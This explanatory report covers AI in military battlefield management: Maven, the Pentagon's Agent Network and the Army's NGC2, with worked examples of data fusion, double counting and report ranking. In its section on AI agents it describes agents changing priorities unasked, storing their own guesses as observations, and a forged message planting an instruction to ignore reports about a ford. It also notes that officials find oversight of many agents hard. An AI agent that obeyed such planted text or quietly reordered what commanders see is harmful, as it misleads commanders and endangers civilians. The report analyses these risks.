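# AI battlefield management systems that analyse and prioritise a shared operating picture

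## What an operating picture is and what AI is meant to add

A battlefield management system is software that military units use to collect, display and share information and orders. Its main product is an operating picture, a shared display of what is happening and of the location and condition of friendly, enemy and civilian people and objects. Armies call this a common operational picture. Some armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems to group related reports, put the most urgent first and suggest responses.

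In a hypothetical example, a battalion commander with several hundred soldiers must order a river crossing in the next ten minutes. Her map display shows her own vehicles in blue and the known enemy in red. Over the past hour, about four hundred reports have reached her headquarters, including drone video, radio messages from scouts, an intercepted transmission, a fuel report, and word that families are sheltering in a school beside the bridge. Two reports put a tank near the bridge, and one of them is forty minutes old. She has time to read perhaps a dozen reports, and her order will depend heavily on which ones she reads.

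Her battalion is one echelon, or level, in the military hierarchy, with companies below it and a brigade and a division above. The brigade commander needs to see the same river on a less detailed map, and the company commander needs to see only his own bank. All of them exercise command and control. Command is the authority to direct forces, and control means adjusting their actions as events unfold. A stale or wrong picture damages control first, because the commander keeps adjusting to a situation that no longer exists.

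Much of the case for speeding this up goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, using training, experience and expectation. Boyd gave it more weight than does the popular version of his idea, which is mostly about speed. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the AI company Scale AI, argues that the American loop is "breaking under the weight of data" and compares AI-assisted command to a chess player who makes three moves for every one of the opponent's. But chess players can see the whole board and the battalion commander cannot, so acting quickly on a wrong picture could leave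 her worse off than taking longer to get a correct one.

### From paper maps to Deep Green

Before computers, the operating picture was a map on which staff officers marked units by hand as reports came in, so it could be no more current than the last report. FBCB2 (Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below), the US Army's vehicle-tracking system, automated part of this work. Each vehicle transmitted its satellite-navigation position, which other vehicles' screens showed as a blue icon. Crews still had to enter enemy sightings by hand, so the picture was much more dependable for friendly forces than for the enemy.

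DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed Command Post of the Future, aiming to double the speed and quality of command decisions. The 1st Cavalry Division first used it in Baghdad in 2004, and the Army made it an official programme in 2006. Its users shared one workspace. When an officer moved an event on the map, it moved on everyone else's map too, and a commander at a briefing could open the data behind a symbol instead of looking at a slide. People still interpreted the picture themselves, but the software let them share their interpretations more quickly.

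DARPA tried something far more ambitious with Deep Green, for which it sought proposals in 2008. A commander would sketch a plan on a screen, and a component called Blitzkrieg would simulate its probable results from the present situation, without doing any planning of its own. Another component, Crystal Ball, would update the model with reports from the field, rate the possible futures by likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, and present the best choices to the commander. So the idea of software that gives a commander options predates the language models behind today's AI agents by many years.

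### Displaying, fusing, ranking, proposing

These older systems did quite different jobs, but publicity for the new ones often lumps those jobs together under phrases such as "decision advantage". It helps to distinguish four levels of automation, with the bridge as an example.

At the display level, the software puts each report on the map with its source and time. Two sightings of a tank produce two red symbols, and the commander or her staff must work out whether they show one tank or two. The typical fault at this level is a missing or outdated symbol.

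Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. For example, the software can treat a message from scouts and a drone video as evidence about a single tank. It then keeps one track for that tank, which is a running record of its estimated position, movement and identity, and the age of the last observation. This reduces clutter on the screen, but if there were really two tanks, the display shows the commander only one and gives no sign that another is missing.

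Prioritisation ranks items so that some reach a commander first and others may go unseen. For example, a system might put a tank at the top of her alerts for a crossing and a report about a school on the fourth page. If she doesn't read that far, her picture of the crossing will be badly incomplete, even if every item on the display is accurate.

Software that proposes action offers one or more courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission. For example, it might suggest shelling the far bank and crossing at the bridge, or using the ford to the north. Any mistake in the underlying display, fusion or ranking carries over into the proposal. The software may also leave out an option that a good staff officer would have raised.

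A single piece of publicity can cover several of these levels. Lockheed Martin's product page, *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*, advertises "a single, integrated view of the battlefield", which could mean a common map or a fused one. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) quotes an officer of the 4th Infantry Division as saying that the commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data", but also praises the speed of AI analysis. A good system would let a commander move between raw data and an analysed selection of it, but the two are different products and can go wrong in different ways.

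### What the United States is fielding

The Maven Smart System started in 2017 as Project Maven, which had the narrow job of using image recognition to point intelligence analysts to objects of interest in drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the footage. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls that good models helped little while analysts had to switch between eight unconnected screens and build PowerPoint slides. The team therefore put engineers beside the users and built tools around their work. Stanley's office now runs Maven as one of its flagship programmes. The government owns the platform, and the software company Palantir develops it.

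*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as transport. By May 2026, Stanley counted more than 50,000 users. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Corps's earlier licence had covered only certain commands on one secret network.

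All these people use it in quite different ways. Terrill reports that the Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, a fielded function that belongs mostly to the level of display. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes a fuller version, in which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results in one interface. It is less clear how far Maven itself proposes action. An article that SoylentNews reposted describes a tool that recommends weapons and munitions for each target, but its description of the platform rests on Palantir's public demonstrations. A seller's demonstration is some evidence that the function exists, but not of which headquarters use the tool or how often officers take its advice.

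European Command and Stanley's office have developed the Decision Advantage Environment, which turns Maven into a command-and-control system meant to replace the command's older common operating picture. Stanley told Congress that people now regard it as the "gold standard" for work across staff departments. He gave no measurements to support this and did not make clear whether the command has switched off the old display.

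AI agents already run inside Maven in at least one headquarters. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing which sources to query and which tools to use. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported in November that technical specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built applications beside the operators during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays more of that interview. One tool collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect basing or overflight rights. Another gave the commander a digest of the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements. The official said about half of the 33 tools stayed in use, but Vincent's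 outlet reported no independent check of that count. These tools belong at the level of ranking because a summary leaves things out, though staff would probably call them summaries.

Agent Network is the Pentagon's plan to do this on a much larger scale. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, launched the project on 25 June 2026. Stanley's office leads it together with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named companies are Palantir and Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI agents. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the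 first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, and the department wants one common network of agents so that units don't each have to build their own.

That would take Agent Network through all four levels, up to proposing action. It is unclear how much of this existed at launch. The officials described the scanning in the present tense but most of the benefits in the future tense, and they promised testing throughout development and fielding. They named no headquarters where the agents were already producing options and gave no date for first use. On that evidence, Agent Network has been launched as a project, but its function is still only promised, and "within seconds" is a developer's figure.

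The word "agent" is little help in judging such announcements, because it covers tools as different as one that finds a statute and one that proposes a target. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* describes agents as AI entities that do tasks for a user, and one of its examples is a scheduled search. Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, including some that search the US Code.

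The US Army has its own programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the older systems each served one function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace, and NGC2 replaces them with unified data for every echelon from the single soldier to the corps, a formation of several divisions. For a logistics officer, the aim is to move from late, piecemeal unit reports to a common picture timely enough to act on, according to the U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*.

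The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) is built on a common data layer, a shared base from which different applications can draw the same information. In June 2026 the Army made the defence company Anduril the lead on this layer. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry carry data between the front line and remote servers, while Raft supplies the registries of available data and the tools that convert it from one form to another. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reported in October that nine more companies would share $93.6 million over one year to write applications that run on the layer. Connecting the data makes a common display possible and provides the input for fusion. Whether NGC2 also ranks reports or proposes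 plans depends on which applications a unit runs, so a claim that "NGC2 works" can mean several things.

Two divisions tried out prototypes for about a year, and after a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 the Army declared the system ready to scale. However, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that soldiers cooled the hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water. It also reports that a new set of drones was not connected to NGC2 at the time of the test, so anything those drones saw had to reach the shared picture by another route, if it reached it at all.

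Fielding has nonetheless begun. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported that the Texas-based corps started to receive the basic layers in September, becoming the first unit to replace an older network with the new one under a consolidated fielding process. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, comes next, but the completion date is uncertain. Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps* reports that Anduril expects to finish by the end of 2027, with no fixed plan for the divisions after that. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives the goal as the end of fiscal 2027, which falls in September, and quotes the corps commander as saying that the pace depends on resources outside his control. The Army had asked for $904 million for the year, but in late October Congress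 had still not passed the defence bill. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* describes a provision in the previous year's bill to withhold half the programme's money until the Army supplied more information. In *Army Modernization* (2026), GAO, the congressional audit office, was still asking for better schedule and cost information in August 2026.

Other countries also have battlefield management systems. Britain, Germany and Denmark are among the users of SitaWare, made by the Danish company Systematic, and Ukraine has a system called Delta. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to the article on SoylentNews. But the largest claims for AI agents come from the American programmes.

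### Three claims

Backers of nearly all these systems claim that commanders will decide faster, that they will decide on better information, and that people will stay in charge. The launch announcement for Agent Network includes all three claims.

Speed is the benefit officials stress most. In Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that whoever can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest will win. The difficulty is knowing which interval each claim measures. In the Agent Network announcement, "within seconds" is the time until options appear. It excludes the time the commander at the river then needs to read them, question one, call the scouts and decide. Osborn credits NGC2 with cutting the time from sensor to weapon to milliseconds, and in the next paragraph with cutting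 it from minutes to seconds. Milliseconds are plausible for sending a message across a network, but too short for an officer to check a target.

Reliability depends on both the accuracy of the picture and the quality of the decision. An accurate picture can still lead to a poor decision, and commanders have made sound decisions on bad pictures by distrusting them. The department promises "the most current and accurate operational picture possible". Washington Technology counters with an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the fragment of text it handles at one step, and Sikka argues that it cannot avoid errors on tasks that need more. This objection is weaker when an agent can hand a calculation to another program, such as a route planner, than when the model itself must judge which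 of four hundred reports matter, since no separate program simply computes that answer.

The claim that people remain in charge is the hardest to test, because it can be formally true even when it doesn't hold in practice. The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders keep every decision. MeriTalk describes the people as having "supervisory roles". Tadross and Jonker foresee a move from humans "in the loop", where a person must approve an action before it happens, to humans "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in. All of these arrangements could be described as people being "in charge", though they involve different amounts of control. A stricter test is human oversight, meaning whether people can actually understand, question, correct or stop what the system does. A defence intelligence security official who was not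 directly involved in Agent Network told Washington Technology that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Oversight also takes up some of the time the software is meant to save. Suppose the software offers the battalion commander three ways across the river and she picks the bridge. She is responsible for that order. If the report about the school stayed on the fourth page and she never saw it, she has approved a risk to the families inside without knowing they were there.

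## How software builds, ranks and distributes the picture

A ranking put the report about the families in the school on the fourth page, but the report had already gone through several other steps. Suppose the scouts on the near bank see cracks in one of the bridge's piers and report them by radio at 10:05. (The bridge and all the numbers attached to it are illustrative.) Their message goes through the same steps. Software has to turn it into data, give it a time and a place, match it to an object on the map, combine it with earlier reports on that object, rank it against everything else that came in and send it to the right screens. A mistake at any of these steps may not be visible on the finished map.

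The standard description of this work is the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a Pentagon committee whose data fusion group drew it up in the late 1980s. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 paper by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, starts from a version with five levels. Level 0 deals with raw signals, such as the pixels in a video frame, and Level 1 with single objects, such as a vehicle or a building. Level 2 covers the relationships among objects, such as whether six trucks form a convoy. Level 3 estimates how the situation affects one's own forces and goals. Level 4 adjusts the process itself, for instance by requesting another look at a bridge. The levels can run in any order, despite their numbering.

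The numbering has caused much confusion. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint, counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, in which "Level 2" can mean three different things. In ISIF (2024), an issue of the International Society of Information Fusion's magazine, some of the model's developers say of it, "We made it up." A supplier's promise of "Level 2 fusion" means little until the supplier explains which scheme it is using, so the plain names of the steps are a safer guide.

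### From a message to a track

Ingest means converting a report into a form the software can use. This was long the most tedious part of the work, because sensors had their own data formats and analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as saying that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those percentages are his recollection rather than a measurement. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The War Data Platform, the Pentagon's store of operational data, was drawing on about 4,000 by May 2026, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*.

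A radar return arrives as numbers and needs little interpretation, but the scouts' message is a sentence, so the software must work out which bridge they mean and how bad the cracks are. If they said that the bridge "might not take the tanks" and the software records this as "bridge damaged", its later calculations won't account for the scouts' doubt.

Next the software puts all reports on the same clock and map grid, which fusion engineers call common referencing. If a drone's clock runs 30 seconds slow, a truck travelling at 10 metres a second will appear 300 metres from its position in another sensor's report, and the map may show it as two trucks. The relevant time is that of the sighting, which can be well before the message arrived. The scouts may have seen the cracks at 9:50 and waited fifteen minutes for a clear radio channel.

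Matching a report to an existing track is easy for a bridge, which stays in place, but much harder for a vehicle. The usual method compares the gap between the report and the track's predicted position with the uncertainty in both. Engineers express that uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error, so a variance of 100 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 10 metres. If the track has a variance of 100 and the report one of 300, the gap has a variance of 400, so a typical gap is 20 metres. A report 25 metres from the prediction probably belongs to the track, but one 100 metres away probably doesn't, so the software opens a new track for it.

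Air traffic controllers have the same problem, as Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom describe in ISIF. A sensor report typically doesn't identify the aircraft, or may identify it wrongly, and a false reading can look like a sudden turn. One solution spreads a doubtful report across all the tracks it might belong to, in proportion to the likelihood of each. However, this could merge the tracks of neighbouring aircraft, a fault that also matters when counting tanks. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adopted a later version that avoids the merging, and its tracking system now runs in 43 member states. Fusion of this kind is therefore mature for aircraft, but most aircraft carry transponders and their pilots want to be seen, whereas enemy crews hide their vehicles and put out decoys.

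Once the software has matched a report to a track, it can update the track. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It first predicts the object's current position from its last estimated position and velocity, and increases the uncertainty in case the object has since changed speed or direction. It then corrects the prediction with the new report, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. If the prediction has variance P and the report has variance R, the estimate moves P / (P + R) of the way from the prediction to the report, and its new variance is P × R / (P + R).

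Say the filter predicts that a truck is 1,000 metres along a road, with a variance of 100, and a drone measures it at 1,020 metres, also with a variance of 100. The fraction is one half, so the new estimate is 1,010 metres and its variance falls to 50. With a poorer sensor, whose variance is 300, the estimate would move only to 1,005 metres and its variance would fall only to 75.

Real vehicles turn and brake, so a tracker may run several filters at once, each for a different kind of motion, and weight them by how well they fit recent reports. An early air traffic version covered steady flight, changes of speed, right turns and left turns. A basic Kalman filter also assumes that errors follow a bell curve around a single best guess. This fails when a truck could have taken either branch of a fork in the road, because averaging the two possible positions places it in the field between them.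 Particle filters, which keep a large set of weighted guesses, can represent both branches but need more computing.

As well as an object's position, a track needs an estimate of what the object is. The software usually makes this estimate by comparing the evidence with patterns that somebody has defined or a model has learned. In Maven, according to CSIS, image-recognition models put a yellow box round a possible target in live video, and users check the label. Groups of objects are harder to identify. Llinas and colleagues give the example of a convoy, which one definition treats as any cluster of vehicles, while another requires particular roles, such as a lead vehicle. The same six trucks may fit only the first definition. They also warn that ready-made patterns work badly against unpredictable opponents.

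Sometimes a report contradicts the track. For example, a drone showed a bridge intact at 9:30, but scouts now report cracks. Either the cracks were already there and the drone's picture was too coarse to show them, or something hit the bridge afterwards. Llinas and colleagues call the correction belief revision in the first case and belief update in the second. The commander needs to know which it is, because if something hit the bridge in the past half-hour, the enemy can probably hit it again while she is crossing.

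### One report counted three times

This arithmetic depends on each new report being new evidence, which on a military network it often isn't. The scouts radio the battalion about the cracks and also tell their company, which mentions them in its situation report. The brigade then copies that entry into a summary for all its battalions. The battalion headquarters now has three messages about the pier, all based on one observation.

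Suppose the staff put the chance that the bridge was unsafe at 0.2 before scouts reported cracks, and that scouts are four times as likely to report cracks at an unsafe bridge as at a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 4). The odds that the bridge is unsafe are the chance that it is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe, so they start at 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. At that probability, the sensible course is to send an engineer to inspect the bridge.

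If the software treats the three messages as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times. The odds become 0.25 × 64, or 16, and the probability becomes 16/17, about 0.94. The second and third messages added no new information, but the display now shows the bridge as almost certainly unsafe, and the commander may send her battalion to the ford instead. Fusion engineers call this double counting or rumour propagation, and Llinas and colleagues also call it self-intoxication.

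The same error affects position estimates. If two headquarters hold copies of one estimate with a variance of 100 square metres, and the software combines them as though they were independent sightings, the Kalman formula gives a variance of 50 square metres. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) includes a small example of this case and notes that the reduction is unjustified because the second copy adds no independent information. On the commander's map, the truck's symbol would stay in place but the circle of uncertainty around it would shrink, so she would have less reason to ask for another look.

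Two estimates can also share information without being copies. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, mentions data streams that rely on the same map and streams that already contain each other's measurements. Even two separate radars can share an error. If both radars' filters assume that the truck is driving straight and it turns, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

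Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how much they have in common. Like ordinary fusion, it works with the inverse of each variance, which measures how much information an estimate carries. But it gives the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the two original variances, P is the combined variance, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The software normally chooses w to make the result as precise as possible. If both original variances are 100, P is 100 for every w. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the result is consistent for any w, which means roughly that the stated uncertainty is never too small. This holds only if P₁ and P₂ don't understate the errors in the original estimates.

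This safety reduces precision. If two scouts did see the truck independently, the right variance is 50, but covariance intersection still gives 100. *State Estimation* calls such results pessimistic. The loss matters less when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate from east to west (variance 100) but poor from north to south (variance 10,000), and another has the opposite pattern. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of about 198 in each direction. Treating the sensors as independent would give 99, so covariance intersection still keeps most of the advantage of having both.

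Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion theory as mature for cases where the overlap between estimates is unknown, but as an active research area for cases where it is partly known. Military headquarters mostly face the partly known case, because they know where some of their reports came from, but not all.

Covariance intersection works on numerical estimates such as positions. For a sentence about a pier, a record of origin is better protection. Llinas and colleagues call this pedigree, meaning any information that has to travel with a message so that the receiving computer can process it correctly. Here it would include who looked at the pier, when, and an identifier that every relay copies. The software could then recognise three messages as one observation and multiply by 4 only once. But the record has to survive rewriting.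 If the brigade writes only that "reporting indicates damage to the bridge", no program can reliably tell that summary from an independent report.

Most common fusion methods treat all sources as equally reliable, an assumption that Llinas and colleagues say is often wrong. A system that records where each report came from can give less weight to a sensor that has been unreliable, or leave it out.

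*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that developers check for overconfidence by comparing the software's errors with its estimated uncertainty. If new reports should fall within about 15 metres of the filter's predictions but keep falling 40 metres away, the filter isn't accounting for an overlap, a timing error or a fault in its model of a sensor. This check works well for a truck that drones see every minute, but not for one that hasn't been seen again, because there are no new reports to compare with the predictions.

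### How quickly a track goes out of date

Even a well-fused estimate loses value once the sensor stops observing the target. After ten minutes without an observation, a target that can move at 10 metres a second could be up to 6 kilometres away. With no obstacles, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square kilometres. One of the commander's two reports of a tank near the bridge is forty minutes old, and at that speed the tank could now be up to 24 kilometres away.

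These distances are upper limits, because roads, woods and the river restrict where a vehicle can go. A Kalman filter accounts for elapsed time by increasing the variance of its estimate at each prediction, but how well this works depends on its model of movement. If that model is based on steady driving, the filter will keep moving a truck's symbol along the road after the truck has pulled into a wood.

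The display may not show this uncertainty. A sharp symbol at the tank's last known position encourages the commander to assume that it is still there. A symbol that fades, or a ring that widens with time, represents the uncertainty better, though a few hundred rings would cover the map. Deleting old tracks after a fixed time is also risky, because the commander may assume that nothing is there when the map shows an empty area.

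Records of fixed sites go out of date in another way, because a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct. Stale data of this kind have come up in the inquiries into the American strike at Minab, in Iran. An expiry time based on an object's speed would never flag such a record. The record needs a separate date for each fact, so that a user can see when somebody last checked the location and when somebody last checked who was inside.

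### Ranking the reports

After fusion, the headquarters still has more items than anyone can read. In the JDL model, deciding what matters falls mostly to Levels 2 and 3, which Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, calls situation assessment and impact assessment. A simple way to turn such an assessment into a reading order is to give each report a score:

priority = probability × consequence × urgency

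Probability is the chance that the report describes a real problem. Consequence is how bad the problem would be, and urgency is how much the commander would lose by waiting. Real systems may work differently, and a language model that sorts messages may not use an explicit score. CSIS mentions an algorithm in Maven that ranks the forces available for a strike, but gives no rule for ranking incoming reports.

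Suppose three reports need the commander's attention at once. The bridge may be unsafe. One of her platoons has not answered its radio for twenty minutes, which could mean a flat battery or an ambush. A drone has found an unidentified convoy moving towards the river. In this example, consequence runs from 1 to 10 and urgency from 1 to 3. The last two columns show the scores after someone changes one input.

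| Report | Probability | Consequence | Urgency | Score | Convoy's consequence raised to 9 | Bridge's urgency cut to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon out of contact | 0.4 | 10 | 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Damaged bridge | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Unidentified convoy | 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 |

At first the platoon ranks first and the convoy last. If an officer decides that the convoy may be carrying refugees and raises its consequence from 5 to 9, the convoy moves to the top. If the commander instead delays the crossing by an hour, the bridge becomes less urgent and drops to the bottom. The reports are the same in every column. Double counting can also change the order. If the software counts the scouts' message three times, the bridge's probability rises to 0.94 and its score to about 17, ahead of a platoon that may be under fire.

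A person has to choose the figure for consequence, because no sensor supplies it. Somebody, possibly a programmer a year earlier, chose 6 for a bridge and 10 for a platoon. Armies have long made this choice by hand. They list the questions a commander most wants answered, and her staff use the list to decide when to interrupt her. Software can work from the same list, but the commander would need to be able to see and change the figures.

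Multiplication also pushes unlikely disasters down the list. If the report about families in the school is given a probability of 0.1 because it came second-hand, it scores 3, well below the convoy, even with the highest consequence and urgency. A headquarters could require that reports on certain subjects always reach a person whatever their score, but the reports each rule adds would take up room on the list.

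The list has a cutoff, so it can leave out reports that matter. Suppose, again for illustration, that 400 reports arrive each hour, 10 of them matter, and the display shows 20, including 9 of those 10. The software has found 90 per cent of the important reports and kept 380 reports off the display. It has also missed one important report every hour, or 24 a day. A good success rate can therefore leave many misses when the volume is high.

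An officer who reads ten of the 380 hidden reports at random has less than a 3 per cent chance of finding the missing one. Showing 40 reports instead of 20 might include it, but at thirty seconds each, staff would spend twenty minutes of every hour reading instead of ten. The omissions probably won't be random. If developers trained the ranking model on cases where tanks mattered and schools rarely came up, it could leave out the same kind of report hour after hour. Staff don't see those reports, so they can't tell the developers about them.

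### What AI agents add

Most of these methods are older than today's language models. An agent built on a language model can also take over work that used to need a person who could read, search and write. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic design. Staff give the agent a goal through an operator interface. A control program called the orchestrator breaks the goal into tasks and repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next action. The agent can use tools, such as a database search or a request to a sensor, and can delegate tasks to subagents. Its memory holds material from the current and earlier sessions.

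An agent assigned to monitor the crossing, for example, might look up the bridge's load limit in an engineering database and find the scouts' message about the pier. If the latest drone image is 35 minutes old, it might request a new one. It would then write two sentences for the commander. A junior staff officer could do the same in perhaps half an hour of uninterrupted work.

Airbus is developing a system along these lines and has defined about 90 specialised agents for it. They include a data selector, which picks out relevant images, sensor data and text, and a tasking agent, which can send a drone or satellite to collect more. The company plans to show the results on a map as well as in a chat window, and eventually to link agents on soldiers' handheld devices with those at regional headquarters. It also aims to prevent hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model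 presents as fact, and to make results traceable. This is Airbus's own description of its plans, and it includes no test results.

Language models may also find patterns that a person would miss. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of detections from image-recognition models and pick out patterns over time. CSIS relays his account, which doesn't include an error rate.

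Unlike older fusion systems, which process whatever engineers have connected to them, an agent can choose its sources. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the shared picture for a group of warships. It queries radars, aircraft, submarines and allied networks to fill what it assesses as gaps in the picture. This could save a great deal of staff time, but it could also move some authority from the staff to the software. If the agent wrongly classes an area as well covered, it won't query the sensor that could correct the mistake, and the area will look quiet on the map.

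An agent's summary may leave out details that fusion needs. For example, one subagent might report "bridge probably unsafe" while another, working from the brigade's summary, reports "damage to bridge confirmed". Both reports may be based on the same message from the same scouts, but the orchestrator has no identifiers to compare and no variances to combine. This could happen in two of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues use, where subagents at different echelons or in allied forces exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. An agent could attach the original identifiers to each sentence it writes, but its designers would have to require that.

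Memory across shifts is useful because the officer who comes on duty at midnight would otherwise depend on a handover note. In the warship scenario, however, the agent passes on its inferences and observations without distinguishing between them. At the river, the agent might similarly infer at six in the evening, from a lack of new sightings, that the convoy has halted. By midnight, "convoy halted north of the river" would sit in its memory beside things that drones filmed. If the agent later used that entry as evidence, it would be counting its own guess as a report. Labelling each entry as observed, reported or inferred would reduce the danger, as long as the agent kept the label when summarising the entry.

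An agent may also change priorities without being told to. If the bridge drops down the list, the cause could be new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intentions, and the new order would look the same either way. A language model can also mistake text in outside material for an instruction. A forged message might include an instruction to disregard reports about the ford.

Richard and colleagues illustrated these faults with invented scenarios and ran no tests of their own, so their work doesn't show how often the faults would occur in a real headquarters. They also explain that agents are hard to test because an agent's sources and memory keep changing after the test.

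### Units with weak connections

A headquarters usually has computers and a network, while the company commander on the river bank may have a tablet and a radio that the enemy is jamming. Stanley told Congress that Maven provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from a forward-deployed operator to the president, but the operator's view depends on data getting through.

Distance alone can make the picture harder to distribute. In the Pacific, the American command's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, and data for special operations troops might also pass through Tampa, Florida. Defense One reports that Bala Selvam, who became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025, found that developers had mostly built their systems in places with excellent networks. He and the cloud company AWS planned to replace large computing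 nodes that each served a whole division with smaller ones for battalions, and to use smaller AI models that need less power. The plan relies on units having a connection until a conflict starts, with most of the analysis running in the cloud. Once fighting cuts the link, a battalion would have only the models and data it already holds.

Data centres are also targets. Early in the 2026 war, Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. His office has been installing Maven-linked nodes with forward units in the region. It also plans self-contained computing units of up to one megawatt that could analyse drone video without an outside connection.

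Over a weak link, somebody has to decide what to send. A track takes a few hundred bytes, whereas a minute of drone video can take tens of megabytes. Chong, Govaers and Koch explain in ISIF that sending local estimates instead of raw measurements saves capacity and spreads the computing across several places. However, a company commander who receives only the estimate can't check the video if he doubts that the truck on his screen is a truck.

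A unit that loses its connection keeps working from a local copy of the picture, and the copies begin to differ. Suppose the headquarters and the company share an estimate of where a truck is parked, with a variance of 100, when the link fails. Each then gets one new sighting of its own, also with a variance of 100, which reduces the variance of its estimate to 50. When the link returns, the software has to merge the two estimates. Treating them as independent gives a variance of 25, which is too low because it counts the old shared estimate twice. Counting it once gives the correct figure of about 33. Covariance intersection, which doesn't require knowing how much the estimates overlap, gives 50.

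To get 33, the software must identify exactly what the two copies had in common when the link failed, and it can use the record of origin to do so. Alternatively, each side can send only what it has gathered since the last exchange, so that nothing old is counted twice. Chong, Govaers and Koch write that this approach is widely used to combine tracks and performs well even when its assumptions don't quite hold. The approach is harder to apply when five or six units have been exchanging data in different combinations while out of contact with headquarters.

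Averaging cannot resolve some conflicts between reports. For example, while the link is down, the company marks the bridge as unsafe at 10:05. At 10:10, an officer at headquarters marks it as usable, based on a photograph from 9:30. A common database rule, keeping the latest entry, would erase the better information. Sorting by time of observation would work here, but a later observation can also be worse, for instance if it is made through smoke. Llinas and colleagues argue that when several unreliable sources report on an unchanging situation, the order in which their reports arrive is unrelated to the reports' importance. The method they describe keeps every report, including contradictory ones, and shows the most credible consistent set. If new evidence arrives, the software can restore a report it had set aside. The commander should be able to see that the reports disagree, since she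 may want to choose between "usable" and "unsafe" herself.

Access rules also make copies of the picture differ. An intercepted transmission may be too secret for the company's network, and an allied unit may not be allowed to see it. Moving data between networks with different levels of secrecy requires special equipment and approvals. Selvam told an audience that if he solved this problem, he would have it carved on his tombstone. To speed up releases to allies, Maven has a feature that tracks disclosure policy, handles requests and automatically sends material that partners may see. CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, says the feature includes a policy library that uses a language model. An error there could disclose secrets to people who aren't allowed to see them, or withhold a warning from people who need it.

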